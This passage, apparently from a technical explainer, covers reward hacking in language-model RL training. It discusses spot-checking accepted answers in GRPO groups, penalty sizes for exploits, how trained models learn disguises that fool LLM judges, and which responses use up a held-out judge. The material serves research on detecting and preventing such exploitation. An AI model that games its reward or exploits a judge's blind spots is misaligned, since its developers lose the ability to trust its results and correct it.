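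Li, Wang and colleagues found that it mattered greatly which answers they tested. In a GRPO group of 16, an exploit gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only accepted answer, but only 0.56 if 12 answers are accepted. They therefore tested the groups with the fewest accepted answers first, and exploitation fell to almost nothing within about ten steps in all three runs. When they tested groups in random order, exploitation rose to between 36% and 52%, and the top of that range is about the same as the rate with no tests.

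The size of the penalty mattered just as much. An accepted answer earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If every accepted answer in a group is an exploit, lowering the exploits to 0.5 gives every answer in the group the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that group. A reward of −2.5 puts exploits as far below ordinary failures as they had been above them. In a version of the test that checked eight groups per step, giving exploits 0.5 left the exploitation rate at 46%, while giving them −2.5 cut it to 0.04%.

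Testing 20% of accepted answers was enough, but 10% was not. Rentschler and Roberts needed far fewer known answers to prevent a model from gaming its reward from the start. This may mean that prevention takes less checking than correction, though their reward formula was also different. The loophole runs lasted only 40 steps, and the full tests were reliable. If a language model replaced those tests, the model being trained would learn to exploit that judge's blind spots.

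### Which responses use up the held-out judge

The responses differ in how much of the held-out judge's opinion reaches the optimiser.

| Response | What the optimiser gets from the held-out judge | Is it still a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the checkpoint it rates highest | One choice among a few checkpoints | Yes, but that rating is too high |
| Roll back and change the settings | One more round of adaptation | Yes, for a few rounds |
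| Switch to an unused training judge | The news that the old judge failed | Yes |
| Add ground-truth cases from another source | Nothing | Yes |
| Write a penalty based on its explanations | A description of what it dislikes | Only partly |
| Penalise the outputs it rejects | Its verdicts | No |
| Make it the training judge | Its verdicts | No |

Even a held-out judge can become less accurate when the model is trained with a penalty from another judge. In Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge that supplied the penalty lost 43% of its accuracy during training. Three other judges, which had no influence on the reward, lost 30% to 34% on the same outputs. The model had learned disguises that worked on all four, though stronger judges or better prompts might have reduced the loss.

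A gap that closes after a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the exploit has gone. The developer should confirm that it has gone by using the known-answer tasks left out of training, or by having people read the outputs closely enough to check the claims in them.
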